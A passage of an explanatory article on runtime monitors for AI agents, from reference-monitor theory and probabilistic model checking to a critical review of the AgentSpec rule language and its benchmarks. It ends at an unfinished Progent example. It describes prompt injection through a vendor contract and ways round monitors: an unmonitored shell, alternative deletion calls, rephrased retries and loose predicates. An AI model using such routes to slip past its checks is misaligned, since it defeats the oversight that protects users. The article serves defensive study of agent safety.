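# Runtime enforcement of AI agent safety: rule languages and probabilistic model checking

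## How an agent's actions are intercepted, and the concepts needed

Runtime enforcement keeps a program within set rules while it runs. A separate piece of software intercepts each action before the program takes it, checks it against the rules, and allows or blocks it. Firewalls and operating systems have worked this way for decades. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built the same kind of software for AI agents. An agent here is a program in which a language model or other controller repeatedly chooses an action, has it carried out, and reads the result.

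Most of the actions that matter are tool calls, in which the agent runs outside software with particular arguments, for example to execute a shell command, send an e-mail or make a payment. An agent can delete files or move money this way before anyone reads its output, so reviewing the output afterwards is too late.

Some enforcement systems compare each tool call with written rules. Others use records of earlier runs to estimate how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state, and intervene when that probability gets too high. The theory behind the written rules comes from computer security, and much of it predates 2006. The probability calculations come from probabilistic model checking, a branch of software verification.

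### The agent loop

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), which presents a rule language of the same name, gives the example of a user who asks an agent with access to financial tools to transfer 100 dollars to Bob. The program around the language model sends the model this instruction and descriptions of the available tools. The model outputs text that names a tool and its arguments (transfer, Bob, 100). The program parses that text, calls the bank's software and receives a result, such as a confirmation or an error message. It adds the result to the model's input, and the model generates its next output. This loop repeats until the model outputs text marking the task as finished.

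Wang and colleagues treat such a run as a chain in which states and actions alternate,

$$(s_0,\ a_0,\ s_1,\ a_1,\ \dots,\ s_n)$$

where $a_i$ is an action and $s_i$ is the agent's state just before it. The result of one action determines the next state, and the next action depends on that state and on the user's instruction. The recorded sequence of states, actions and results is a trace.

The language model only produces text, and ordinary code turns that text into a call that acts on the bank account. A developer can therefore add a check to that code without changing the model. In LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, one function runs the agent's loop. Wang and colleagues hook into that function before an action, after its result, and at the end of the task.

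A check made before the tool runs can use the tool's name and arguments, and it is the last check that can prevent the action's effect. In the example, Bob is the user's son, who gets money regularly, but a new employee might also be called Bob. A predicate, which is a yes-or-no test such as "the recipient is a family member", distinguishes the two cases. If the answer is no, the software can ask the user before it pays.

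Once a payment has returned its result, it is too late to block it, but the result of an action can still change what the agent should be allowed to do next. For instance, if a command has just opened a confidential file, a stricter rule might apply to every later e-mail. At the end of the task, the software can check the whole trace for omissions that no single action would have revealed, such as a log entry that the agent never wrote.

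### Prompts, second models and ordinary code

Writing the rule into the prompt, as "never pay anyone outside the family without asking", would be easier but would not enforce it. The rule would be only one part of the text that shapes the model's next output. The model would often comply, but if it didn't, nothing would stop the payment before it reached the bank.

Attackers can exploit this weakness through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads to make it follow their instructions. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) describes an agent that e-mails contracts to a vendor for an employee and might accidentally send confidential data, even without an attacker. If the vendor added a line to one of the contracts asking whoever processes it to attach competitors' price lists as well, the model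 would receive both that line and the employee's request as text, and might act on both.

A developer can also have a second model judge each proposed call or each incoming document. This does put a barrier in front of the tool, provided the program acts on the verdict. The verdict is still an estimate. The second model has an error rate, its answer can shift with the wording, and if it reads the same contract it is exposed to the same planted line. Solko-Breslin and colleagues put prompting and classifier guardrails in one class: experiments have shown that these defences reduce common attacks, but they work heuristically and cannot guarantee that the agent complies with a policy over a whole run. (A policy is the set of rules that a monitor enforces.)

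Code that compares the recipient with a list of approved addresses gives the same verdict every time for the same call and list, and text in a contract cannot change that verdict. But the code checks only the condition, or predicate, that the programmer specified. Checking whether an attachment contains trade secrets is harder to program than checking a list, so a developer who needs that check will probably call a classifier from inside the rule, and the classifier's errors will then affect the rule's verdicts. We therefore learn little about a system from the fact that its rules are in code unless we also know how it evaluates each predicate.

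### The reference monitor

Security engineers dealt with untrusted programs long before language models existed. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Keeping outsiders away from the machine would not stop a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write and run his own programs, so the defence had to be in whatever controlled how those programs ran.

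The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by a program to data, a device or another program against a list of what the user or program may do. The list can be drawn as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and permissions such as read, write or execute in the cells. Anderson set three requirements: the mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the first two.

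Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial machine of the time, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always in force. If the operating system itself is considered the monitor, then the monitor was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, which was too long to test completely.

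The second requirement, now usually called complete mediation, is that every action with an effect passes through the monitor. This requirement causes the most trouble with agents. If a developer puts a check around the e-mail tool but also gives the agent an unmonitored shell, the agent can send the same message with a one-line script without triggering the check, however the e-mail rule is refined.

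Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe a monitor that handles each tool call in three steps. It suspends the proposed call, works out the state that the call would lead to, and evaluates the policy on that projected state. If the policy allows the state, the tool runs and the monitor records the new state. Otherwise, the monitor discards the projection, keeps the old state and sends the agent an explanation so that it can try something else. In their threat model, the attacker may control the instructions and data that reach the agent, and may know both the tools and the policy, but is assumed to be unable to bypass the monitor, switch it off or rewrite the policy. The model therefore assumes Anderson's first two requirements, and whoever deploys the system has to ensure that they hold.

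### What a monitor can enforce by watching and halting

Even a perfectly placed monitor cannot enforce every rule. Some monitors watch a program's steps and terminate the program when the next step would break the policy. Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. "Safety" is a technical term here, so a rule that an agent must always spell names correctly is also a safety property.

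The proof rests on how little the monitor has to go on. It observes one run, the actual one, so the policy must be a matter of judging each run by itself. It has no view of the future. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor cannot wait for a later step to put things right, because the program might stop before that step arrives. So the policy can't allow a violation that later steps would cure. And a monitor that rejects a run has to do so after finitely many steps. Put together, these conditions say that every forbidden run $\sigma$ has a definite point $i$ beyond which nothing can save it:

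$$\text{if } \sigma \text{ violates the policy, then for some } i \text{ every continuation of } \sigma[..i] \text{ violates it}$$

where $\sigma[..i]$ stands for the first $i$ steps of the run.

Schneider's example of an enforceable policy is that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor is a machine with two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", so it needs only one bit of memory. It allows every step in the first state, and a file read moves it to the second. There it still allows every step except a send, for which it has no transition, and it halts the program if it attempts one. Defining the predicate "send" is harder. There may be many ways to send a message, some of them buried deep in the system, and the rule works as intended only if the predicate covers them all. An agent with a shell has many ways to send, so the predicate is hard to define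 even when every shell command passes through the monitor.

Other sensible policies fall outside the class. "A customer who pays is eventually served" is never violated at any particular step, because service might still come at the next one. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after payment, but it cannot make the seller deliver. "No secret information influences what outsiders see" is outside the class because it concerns several runs together. To check whether an output depends on a secret, a monitor would have to compare runs with different secrets, but it observes only one run.

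A monitor can get around the second failure by enforcing a stricter safety property that implies the policy. The ban on sending messages after reading a file is one such substitute. It blocks leaks of the file's contents through messages, but it also blocks many harmless messages. Schneider points out that the extreme case is a policy that permits no runs at all and is therefore never violated. Much of the practical difficulty with rules for agents is that a rule the monitor can check tends to be a cruder version of the one people wanted.

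A monitor that works by halting the program can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. For example, "Nobody may be denied a resource for more than a given number of seconds" is a safety property, but the monitor can't prevent a violation because the clock keeps running after the program halts. If the policy counts execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because halting the program also stops the count.

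Agent monitors usually refuse a single call and tell the agent so, rather than terminating the whole run. Schneider found that letting a monitor choose between notifying the program and halting it does not change which policies can be enforced. But a notified agent can try again, and may phrase the same action in a way the rule does not cover. Several monitors in a row enforce all of their policies together, so a developer can write many small rules and add more later without weakening the old ones.

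### Suppressing and inserting actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), showed that the result depends on how a monitor can respond to a violation, although security researchers had commonly taken it to hold for all monitors. They confirmed the limit for monitors that can only accept an action or halt, which they model as truncation automata. Their edit automata can also insert actions of their own and suppress the program's actions. When an action is suppressed, the program continues as if it had happened, but it has no effect outside the program.

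They also defined proper enforcement of a policy. It must be sound, meaning that the monitor's output always obeys the policy. It must also be transparent, meaning that if the program's run already obeyed the policy, the monitor outputs that run or an equivalent one. Without transparency, a monitor could satisfy any policy that permits inaction by blocking everything.

A truncation automaton cannot enforce the policy that a program which takes any action must eventually write an audit record. If it allows the first ordinary action, the record may never follow, and if it halts the program, it may stop a run that would have complied. An edit automaton suppresses the program's actions until the audit record appears, then releases them all in order. If the record never appears, none of the actions take effect, much as a database applies either all of a transaction's changes or none. Ligatti and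 colleagues prove that this technique enforces every safety property that truncation can, and many others. It still has limits. For example, when there are two or more resources, no edit automaton can enforce the rule that a program must eventually close whatever it opens.

How much of this carries over to agents depends on which actions a monitor can hold back. Ligatti and colleagues give sending an e-mail as an example of one it cannot. The monitor can't pretend to send the message and see what the program does with the reply before deciding whether to send it, because there is no reply unless the message is really sent. Agents run into this problem constantly because they choose each action based on the last result. A monitor can hold back file edits by letting the agent work on a copy, but a web search or a payment has to happen before there is a real result to read. A monitor may also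 be unable to insert an action because it lacks the keys or passwords the action requires.

### Markov chains and PCTL

All the policies so far determine only whether the current action is allowed. They don't catch an action that is permissible in itself but leaves the agent in a position from which things often go wrong. Catching such actions requires a model of what tends to happen next. The simplest is a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC), which consists of a set of states and, for each state, fixed probabilities of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system reached it.

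Suppose that at each step a working agent becomes unsafe with probability 0.02, finishes its task safely with probability 0.18, and carries on working with probability 0.80. Write $x$ for the probability that it ever becomes unsafe. Either this happens at the next step, or the agent carries on and faces the same prospects as before:

$$x = 0.02 + 0.80\,x$$

This gives $0.20\,x = 0.02$, so $x = 0.10$. A 2% risk per step becomes a 10% risk per task because the average run lasts five steps. Adding the probabilities of failing at the first step, the second, the third and so on gives the same figure, $0.02 + 0.80 \times 0.02 + 0.80^2 \times 0.02 + \dots = 0.10$. A lecture on the website of PRISM, a program that performs such calculations, sums a similar series for a system that tries to send a message. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.98, fails with probability 0.01 and stays pending with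 probability 0.01, so the probability of succeeding without any earlier failure is 98/99.

With more states, there is one unknown and one equation for each state, and a computer solves the equations together. This is called probabilistic model checking. Software takes a model and a property and computes the exact probability that the property holds.

People usually state the property in PCTL, short for probabilistic computation tree logic. The formula

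$$P_{\le 0.05}\,[\,F\ \textit{unsafe}\,]$$

reads "the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state is at most 5%", with $F$ for "eventually". It is true or false of a given state, and for the working agent above it is false, because the probability is 10%. One can also leave out the bound and ask for the number itself, or limit the number of steps. The probability that the agent becomes unsafe within five steps is about 6.7%, and within ten steps about 8.9%. A monitor can use the complement, the 90% chance of staying safe, and intervene when it falls below a chosen threshold.

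The answer is exact only for the probabilities in the model. If the true risk per step were 0.04, with 0.18 for finishing and 0.78 for carrying on, the answer would be 0.04/0.22, or about 18%, and solving the first equation more precisely would not reveal this. The model also assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state. A language model reads the history of its task, so two situations that look alike now may lead to different behaviour later. Designers deal with this by putting the relevant history into the state, as the two-state machine for file reading does with its single bit. A state that records only the truth values of chosen predicates (has the agent read a file, is the recipient approved) is an abstract state. Ten predicates give up to 1,024 abstract states, and the model omits whatever the predicates don't record.

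### Markov decision processes

A Markov chain contains no choices. Its transition probabilities combine the agent's tendencies with chance events in the world. A Markov decision process (MDP) separates them by giving each state one or more possible actions, each with its own probabilities for the next state.

Let an agent face a single decision. Action A leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.1, action B with probability 0.4. If the agent picks A 75% of the time, its risk is

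$$0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.175$$

The MDP does not specify how the agent chooses, so it gives a range of probabilities, from 0.1 for an agent that always picks A to 0.4 for one that always picks B. As Katoen (2018) notes in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, PCTL also applies to MDPs, and a bound then has to hold for every way of choosing. The bound "at most 20%" holds for the agent that picks A three times in four, but not for the MDP, because an agent that always picks B exceeds it.

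A strategy is a rule for choosing actions. The MDP literature mostly calls it a "policy", which can be confused with the security term. Fixing the strategy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, because no choices are left open. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this step to check language models as decision-makers, for properties such as the probability of eventually running out of fuel. "Memoryless" means that the choice depends only on the current state, so the chain can have the same states as the MDP.

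Which of the two models a monitor has learned from past traces matters when the agent's behavior changes. Suppose a prompt injection or an unfamiliar kind of task leads the agent to pick A only half the time. Its risk rises to 0.25, so the estimate of 0.175 is out of date. The range from 0.1 to 0.4 still holds, because the agent's strategy changed but the effects of A and B did not. The drawback is that the range is wide, so a monitor that always assumed 0.4 would intervene in many runs that would have stayed safe.

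PRISM and Storm are the two model checkers that matter most for agent monitors. Storm handles Markov chains and MDPs and accepts models written in PRISM's input language, among others (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020, *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*). Its Python interface makes it convenient to call from an agent's own code. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build an MDP in Python, check properties on it and extract a strategy. For the worst case in the example above, that strategy would be to pick B every time. The tutorial also covers interval MDPs, in which each probability is known only to lie between two bounds. These are well suited to probabilities estimated from a limited number of recorded runs.

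## AgentSpec: rules made of a trigger, a check and an enforcement

AgentSpec is a domain-specific language, a small language built for one purpose, in this case writing safety rules for agents. Wang and colleagues released it in March 2025 and published it in the proceedings of ICSE, a software engineering conference, in April 2026. Each rule consists of an event to wait for, a condition to test, and a response if the condition holds. The monitor is ordinary code that reads a file of these rules and applies them inside the agent's loop.

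### The grammar

An AgentSpec program is a list of one or more rules. This one covers the bank transfer to Bob:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The first line names the rule. The `trigger` line specifies the event that makes the monitor evaluate the rule. For every kind of agent, a rule can trigger when the agent is about to act, when its state has changed, or when it has finished its task. Developers add events for their own field, such as a payment, a robot pouring something, or a car detecting a red light.

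The `check` line lists predicates, and an exclamation mark in front of one means "not". The monitor responds only when all the predicates hold. If none are listed, it responds every time the event occurs. The language has no "or", so someone who wants to confirm transfers that go to a stranger or exceed 500 dollars has to either write two rules or put the "or" inside a predicate.

The check describes an unsafe situation, so a rule is violated when all its predicates are true. An action that violates no rule goes ahead, so an agent with an empty rule file can do anything its tools allow.

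The `enforce` line names one or more responses. The general ones are:

- `stop` puts the "task finished" action in place of the planned action, which ends the whole run.
- `user_inspection` asks the user whether to proceed. If the user agrees, the action goes ahead, and if not, the run ends.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the agent's language model that its plan breaks a rule, and the model plans a different action while still working on the user's request.
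- `invoke_action` carries out an action that the developer chose in advance, with set parameters.

Unlike the monitors in Schneider's proof, which can only halt a program, AgentSpec can therefore also insert and replace actions. However, the replacement in `llm_self_examine` comes from the same model that made the bad plan. If text planted in a document caused that plan, the text may still be in the model's input when it plans again. Wang and colleagues report no separate results for this response, so its reliability is unknown.

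### One payment from start to finish

AgentSpec hooks into LangChain's `iter_next_step` function. Each of the three hooks corresponds to a kind of LangChain object: `AgentAction` when the model has chosen a tool, `AgentStep` when the tool has returned a result, and `AgentFinish` when the task is over.

When the model outputs a request to transfer 100 dollars to Bob, LangChain turns the text into an `AgentAction`. Before LangChain calls the bank's software, the monitor looks for rules with the trigger Transfer and finds `@inspect_transfer`. It then calls the Python function `is_to_family_member`, which can use the user's instruction, the trace so far and the planned transfer.

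If Bob is the user's son, the function returns true. The exclamation mark turns this into false, so the transfer doesn't violate the rule and the bank pays. If Bob is the new employee, the function should return false, and the monitor pauses the run to ask the user. If the user says no, the run ends, and the agent doesn't finish the rest of the task.

Whether the rule works depends on how the function tells the two Bobs apart. If it only looks up the name "Bob" in a list of relatives, it will return true for the employee too, and the rule will fail in the case it was meant for. The function would have to compare account numbers, or something else that differs between the two men, but the five lines of the rule would be the same either way.

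### What the language leaves to Python

AgentSpec uses only the true or false value that a predicate function returns. It does not verify that the function does what its name suggests, and it gives no warning if the function is badly written.

Developers also have to write conditions about the past in Python, because AgentSpec has no keywords for "after", "until" or "never before". To forbid e-mails once the agent has opened a confidential file, a developer would write a predicate such as `has_read_confidential_file`, which receives the trace and searches it. Most of the rule's meaning is then outside the rule file, so an auditor has to read the Python as well, and no program can determine from the rules alone whether two of them contradict each other.

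To detect file deletion by a code agent, Wang and colleagues suggest a predicate function that looks for a command such as `os.system("rm")` in the script the agent is about to run. It would miss a script that deletes the same files through a different library function. Schneider described the same difficulty with the predicate "send", but it is worse here because the agent's tool is a Python interpreter. A single action can be a long script with many effects. AgentSpec's hooks are in LangChain, so it can't intervene between lines of the script, and the monitor has to evaluate all the effects in advance from the script's text.

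One published rule for untrusted websites has two predicates, which check whether a script requests an address that is not on an approved list and whether it writes any output. The rule is meant to catch scripts that spread content from a risky site, but it doesn't check that the output comes from the site, so a script that fetches a page and prints only "done" also meets both conditions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracking how data flows through the script would be more accurate, but consider the simpler check good enough as a first safeguard.

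### When two rules fire at once

An event can activate several rules. Under the formal definition, the monitor applies every response of every activated rule to the trace, but the definition doesn't specify the order of the rules. The order often makes no difference. For example, if one rule calls for `stop` and another for `user_inspection`, the run ends either way, although the user may have to answer an unnecessary question.

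The order does matter when a response adds an action. Suppose one rule stops any transfer to a stranger, and another uses `invoke_action` to log any transfer above 50 dollars. The agent tries to send a stranger 100 dollars. By the definition, `stop` replaces the last step with the finish action, while `invoke_action` adds its action at the end. Afterwards, the run ends only if the last action is the finish action.

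Taken literally, this gives two outcomes, depending on the order of the rules. If the logging rule comes first, `stop` removes the log entry and the run ends without a record. If the stopping rule comes first, the log entry follows the finish action, so the run continues when it should have ended. A programmer could resolve this in the monitor's code, but the rule file would not show how.

Older rule engines have an explicit mechanism for this. Red Hat's *Default Conflict Resolution Strategies* explains that a developer can give each rule a priority number, and the engine gives precedence to the rule with the higher number. The order among rules of equal priority can still be arbitrary, and Red Hat advises developers not to count on any particular order. AgentSpec's grammar doesn't include rule priorities.

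Schneider showed that several monitors in a row enforce all of their policies, but his result was about monitors that halt. A developer who uses only `stop` and `user_inspection` can rely on it and add rules freely. With the other two responses, a new rule can interfere with an old one. The definition of `llm_self_examine` also doesn't include a second round of checks on the replacement action before the agent carries it out. Wang and colleagues describe the monitor as re-evaluating the situation after each action, but by then a harmful replacement has already taken effect.

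### Risky code

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a code agent, a household robot and a self-driving system. They did not compare it with any other safeguard, such as a warning in the prompt or a second model that judges each action.

The researchers tested the code agent on RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of 750 prompts that ask an agent to do something risky, with 30 prompts in each of 25 categories. Some prompts contain the risky code and others describe it in words, for example by asking the agent to add a destructive command to the administrator's shell settings. The agent writes and runs Python scripts. The researchers wrote a rule for each category and counted how often the agent tried to run a script and how often the script violated a rule. Acting as the user, they then examined each flagged script and allowed it if it could do no harm.

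The agent tried to run 422 scripts. It rejected the remaining requests without any help from AgentSpec, and these were mostly the blatant ones. It ran nothing for the 30 prompts about deleting sensitive files and only one script for the 30 about the shell settings, but it ran code for all 30 prompts about predictable cryptography. The results for the 25 categories fall into a few groups:

| Categories | Scripts the agent tried to run | Flagged by a rule | Flagged, then allowed by the researchers |
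|---|---|---|---|
| Missing default case; duplicate key in a list | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Side-channel vulnerability | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| Listing sensitive files; writing risky content; monitoring the system; unsafe deserialization | 63 | 58 | 58 |
| The other 18 | 276 | 272 | 0 |
| **All 25** | **422** | **333** | **58** |

The rules flagged 333 of 422 scripts, or 79%. According to the abstract, AgentSpec prevents unsafe executions in over 90% of cases. The difference probably comes from the first row. The researchers read those 58 scripts and found that the agent had not followed the instructions. For instance, when told to write code with a missing default case, it wrote code without that flaw, so there was nothing to flag. Without the 58 scripts in these two categories, the figure is 333 of 364, or 91%.

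Most of the remaining misses involve side channels, where the rule caught 3 of 25 cases. A side channel leaks a secret indirectly, for example through the time a computation takes, which is hard to recognise in the text of a script.

The last column shows that the researchers themselves judged 58 flags, about one in six, to be false alarms. They allowed every flagged script in four categories and none in the others. For example, all 24 scripts in the deserialization category, which turn stored data back into program objects, only unpacked harmless data that the script itself contained. If we also leave out these 58 scripts, and assume that every script the rules missed was dangerous, AgentSpec stopped 275 of 306 dangerous scripts, or 90%. So the headline figure is about right, provided that the person always answers the monitor's question correctly.

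That condition is doubtful outside the laboratory. In RedCode-Exec, the risky request comes from the user, and `user_inspection` leaves the same user to approve or refuse the action. The researchers knew what each category was supposed to contain and analysed every script carefully. A user who had just asked for the script would have less reason to refuse it and might not be able to read Python.

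The choice of benchmark also affects what the percentage means. Nine of the categories, with 244 of the 422 scripts, concern faulty or insecure code, such as buggy regular expressions, predictable cryptography and badly chosen random seeds. Running such a script once usually harms nobody. It can do harm later if someone builds it into a product, and stopping the agent from executing it doesn't remove it from the agent's answer. Runtime enforcement makes more sense for categories in which execution does the damage, such as posting sensitive files online (14 of 14 flagged) or opening a reverse shell, which gives an outsider control of the computer (6 of 6 flagged).

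RedCode-Exec contains no ordinary programming tasks, so the experiment can't show how often these 25 rules would interrupt developers doing normal work. The rule about websites would probably interrupt them often, since many useful scripts fetch a page and print something.

The abstract of the published version repeats the headline figures of the 2025 preprint unchanged, for this experiment and the others.

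### Household tasks

The second experiment used *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which a language model plans the actions of a robot in a simulated home. It contains hazardous tasks, such as filling a mug with water and pouring it onto a laptop, and safe counterparts, such as pouring the water onto a houseplant. Language models rarely refuse the hazardous tasks. The most cautious combination of agent and model that *SafeAgentBench* reports, the ReAct agent design with GPT-4, rejected 10% of the hazardous tasks that had detailed instructions.

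Wang and colleagues wrote 12 rules for 250 hazardous tasks. One of them applies when the robot is about to pour:

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

The predicate contains a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. In the laptop task, the monitor lets the robot find the mug, fill it, pick it up and find the laptop. When the robot is about to pour, the monitor ends the run because a laptop is not on the list. This rule alone covers 96 of the 250 tasks.

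Without AgentSpec, the agent completed some of the hazardous tasks in nine of the ten categories. In those nine, the share of tasks it completed ranged from 15% for electrical shock to 78.57% for breaking and dropping things, with 68.75% for property damage and 28.57% for fire. In the tenth category, liquid and spill damage, it completed none. With AgentSpec, the share was 0% in all ten categories.

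With AgentSpec, completion of safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. This is a modest drop, about one in every thirteen safe tasks that the agent would otherwise have finished. The agent is not very capable even without AgentSpec, since it fails at about four safe tasks in ten. Some hazards may have failed to occur without AgentSpec only because the agent couldn't complete the hazardous task, so a better agent could complete more of these tasks and leave more for the rules to stop.

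These results are cleaner than those for code because the robot has only a few actions, such as find, pick, put, open, slice and pour, and each is a single event that the monitor identifies by name. The predicate only has to compare an object's name with a list. A Python script, by contrast, can delete a file in dozens of ways, and no list of commands will contain them all. A real robot would also have to recognise the laptop with a camera, and any error in that step could make the predicate's result wrong.

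*AGENTSAFE*, a later benchmark for robots controlled by models that process images as well as text, criticises earlier benchmarks for covering a narrow range of hazards and looking mainly at final outcomes. The second criticism matters for rules like this one because the outcome of the laptop task is safe, yet the run ends with a robot holding a full mug of water over a laptop. The objection that rules of this type react too late led to ProbGuard, a system that predicts violations from earlier runs.

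### Driving

The third experiment used Apollo, self-driving car software whose controller is not a language model. The monitor mostly changes the settings of the component that plans the car's movements, rather than blocking actions. One rule applies whenever the state changes and the vehicle in front is closer than 10 metres. The monitor then sets the distance the car must keep to 10 metres when following, 15 when yielding and 20 when overtaking, and adjusts how the car stops for obstacles. The component still plans the car's movements within those settings.

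Wang and colleagues tested eight scenarios in which the car had broken a traffic law, collided with something or become stuck. In one it entered a junction on a red light, and in another it drove faster than 30 km/h in fog or rain. With the rules in force, the car complied in every run of every scenario.

The AgentSpec paper takes its scenarios and rules from FixDrive, an earlier project on repairing the behaviour of self-driving cars, and its predicates and actions from another earlier system. The 100% therefore shows that AgentSpec can express these rules and apply them correctly in Apollo. It is little evidence of how AgentSpec would handle driving situations for which nobody has yet written a rule.

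### The cost in time

AgentSpec takes 1.42 milliseconds on average to read and parse a rule. Evaluating the predicates takes 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent and 1.11 milliseconds for the household robot. This computation is negligible compared with the average run, which lasts 25.4 seconds for the code agent and 9.82 seconds for the robot.

The responses can take far longer. `stop` is immediate, but `llm_self_examine` calls a language model again, and `user_inspection` takes as long as the user takes to respond. If every rule for the code agent had used `user_inspection`, as the published example does, the monitor would have interrupted a person for 79% of the scripts. The proportion should be much lower in normal use, but these interruptions are still likely to be the system's main drawback.

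### Rules written by a language model

Wang and colleagues tested whether a language model could write the rules, using OpenAI's o1, the strongest model available to them at the time. They gave it a description of the agent and its tools, three sample rules with their Python predicates, and, for the code agent and the robot, a tenth of the risky cases as further examples. They then tested the rules and predicates it wrote on the other nine tenths.

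The experiment measures how well o1 translates a known requirement into working code, because the model did not have to work out what was dangerous. For the code agent, it received RedCode's descriptions of the risks. For the robot, the researchers summarised the dataset in ten guidelines, such as not placing things that should not be heated on a stove burner.

For the code agent, o1's 25 rules caught 87.26% of the risky cases. The figure for the hand-written rules was 91%, but the two may not measure the same thing. 87.26% corresponds to 589 of the 675 prompts in the test set, whereas with the hand-written rules, the agent had tried to run scripts for little more than half of the prompts. So the researchers may have applied o1's rules to risky code from the benchmark rather than to code the agent wrote.

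In the failed cases, o1 did not generalise from its examples. When the examples showed an agent deleting particular configuration files, o1 wrote predicates that recognised those files and directories but missed similar ones.

For household tasks, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, but their explanations of the two figures conflict. Precision normally means the share of interventions that were justified, and recall the share of dangerous cases that the rules caught. Wang and colleagues describe the 95.56% as the share of risky cases in which the rules intervened, which is recall. But they explain the 70.96% partly by unsafe cases that the rules missed, which can't be right if the rules missed fewer than 5% of them.

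The numbers make sense if the labels "precision" and "recall" are swapped. The test set contained 225 hazardous tasks, and 215 of 225 is 95.56%, which would be the recall. If the rules also intervened in 88 safe tasks (a count reconstructed from the percentages), then 215 of 303 interventions were justified, which gives a precision of 70.96%. On this reading, o1's rules caught almost every hazard, but nearly three in ten of their interventions were false alarms. The abstract of the published version still uses the original labels, so a reader who trusts them will conclude that o1's rules miss many hazards and seldom interrupt safe work, when the opposite is more likely.

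The examples of failure support this reading. Given a guideline against pouring liquids where this would be unsafe, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. The hand-written rule avoids this with a list of wettable objects. Other rules missed hazards. One about lighted candles didn't check whether the robot was holding one, and another didn't cover putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. Wang and colleagues conclude that people should state the requirements more precisely. This would help with the pouring rule, but less with the kettle, where the guideline was clear and the model failed to apply it to an unusual object.

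For driving, o1 received the traffic laws but no examples, and its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. In two others, both involving traffic lights, the rule didn't specify the right behaviour. In the last, o1 applied the 30 km/h limit for fog and rain only to the fast lane. Some of the successful rules were crude. To avoid collisions, one stopped the car abruptly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres, while the hand-written rule adjusts the distances smoothly. Both rules pass a test that only checks whether the car broke a law.

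In all three settings, o1 produced rules that looked plausible and ran without error, and people found the mistakes by testing the rules on cases with known answers. A developer with a new agent may have no such cases. Wang and colleagues intend for users to review and approve generated rules, but a missing condition in a Python predicate is easy to overlook. VeriGuard, a later system, has a language model write the policy and tries to prove it correct before use.

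Other researchers derive requirements from existing text. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) derives executable constraints from the instruction files developers write to explain a project's conventions to coding agents. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan) derives a specification for each task from the user's request, on the grounds that a monitor otherwise has nothing to check the agent's actions against. This saves people from writing rules, but a model or program still has to interpret informal language, and o1's trouble with "unsafe results" shows how that can fail.

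### Rules written for the test

One weakness of the hand-written rules for the code agent is that Wang and colleagues wrote them from each category's description of the risk, then tested them on prompts from the same categories. A high score is therefore to be expected.

Wang and colleagues recognise overfitting as a threat to their results. They say they addressed it by splitting the risky cases one to nine, writing the rules from the smaller part and testing them on the larger. This matches the experiment with o1, where 75 of the 750 code prompts and 25 of the 250 household tasks served as examples. The results for hand-written rules on RedCode-Exec are harder to reconcile with such a split. They include 30 test cases for each category, which is all of them, and in three categories the agent tried to run 30 scripts. Setting aside a tenth of the prompts would have left about 27 per category.

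Even a strict division of the data would answer only part of the objection. It would show whether a rule written from three examples of a risk also catches the other 27, which matters because o1's rules for configuration files missed cases beyond their examples. But both parts of the data come from the same 25 categories, so the division can't show what happens when an agent does something harmful outside them. Since AgentSpec allows whatever no rule forbids, such an action would probably go ahead.

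Wang and colleagues also measure how general their rules are by dividing the number of risky cases by the number of rules, which gives 30 cases per rule for code and about 21 for household tasks. The code figure follows from the benchmark's design, which has 30 prompts per category, and would be the same even if the rules caught nothing. The pouring rule, which covers 96 tasks, is better evidence of generality because its predicate lists what is allowed, so it also stops the robot from pouring water onto objects that nobody thought of. For driving, there are six rules for eight scenarios, and no scenarios were held out for a separate test. Measuring how well AgentSpec works against unfamiliar risks would require leaving whole categories out while writing the rules, then testing the agent on those categories.

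## Permission rules for single tool calls: Progent and Cedar

A monitor can also start from the opposite default and refuse every action that no rule allows. This follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the permissions its task requires. An agent's policy lists the tools it may call and the arguments it may pass to them. If the agent tries to delete a database, the monitor refuses the call even if nobody thought about databases when writing the policy.

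A permission missing from such a list stops useful work, and the user soon complains, whereas a prohibition missing from AgentSpec's rules lets a harmful action through, perhaps unnoticed. The harder problem is that each request needs different permissions. A banking agent must be able to send money, but to pay one phone bill it needs access to only one payee. A permanent list of all the user's payees would allow more than that task needs, and writing a new list by hand would take longer than paying the bill.

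### Progent's rule format

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a rule language for tool calls and a way to have a language model write the rules for each task. A rule consists of an effect (allow or forbid), the name of a tool, conditions on the arguments, a fallback for refused calls, and a priority number. Developers write the rules in JSON Schema, a common format for describing structured data, but the paper also uses a more readable notation. In that notation, a policy for one payment to Apple could look like this:

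```
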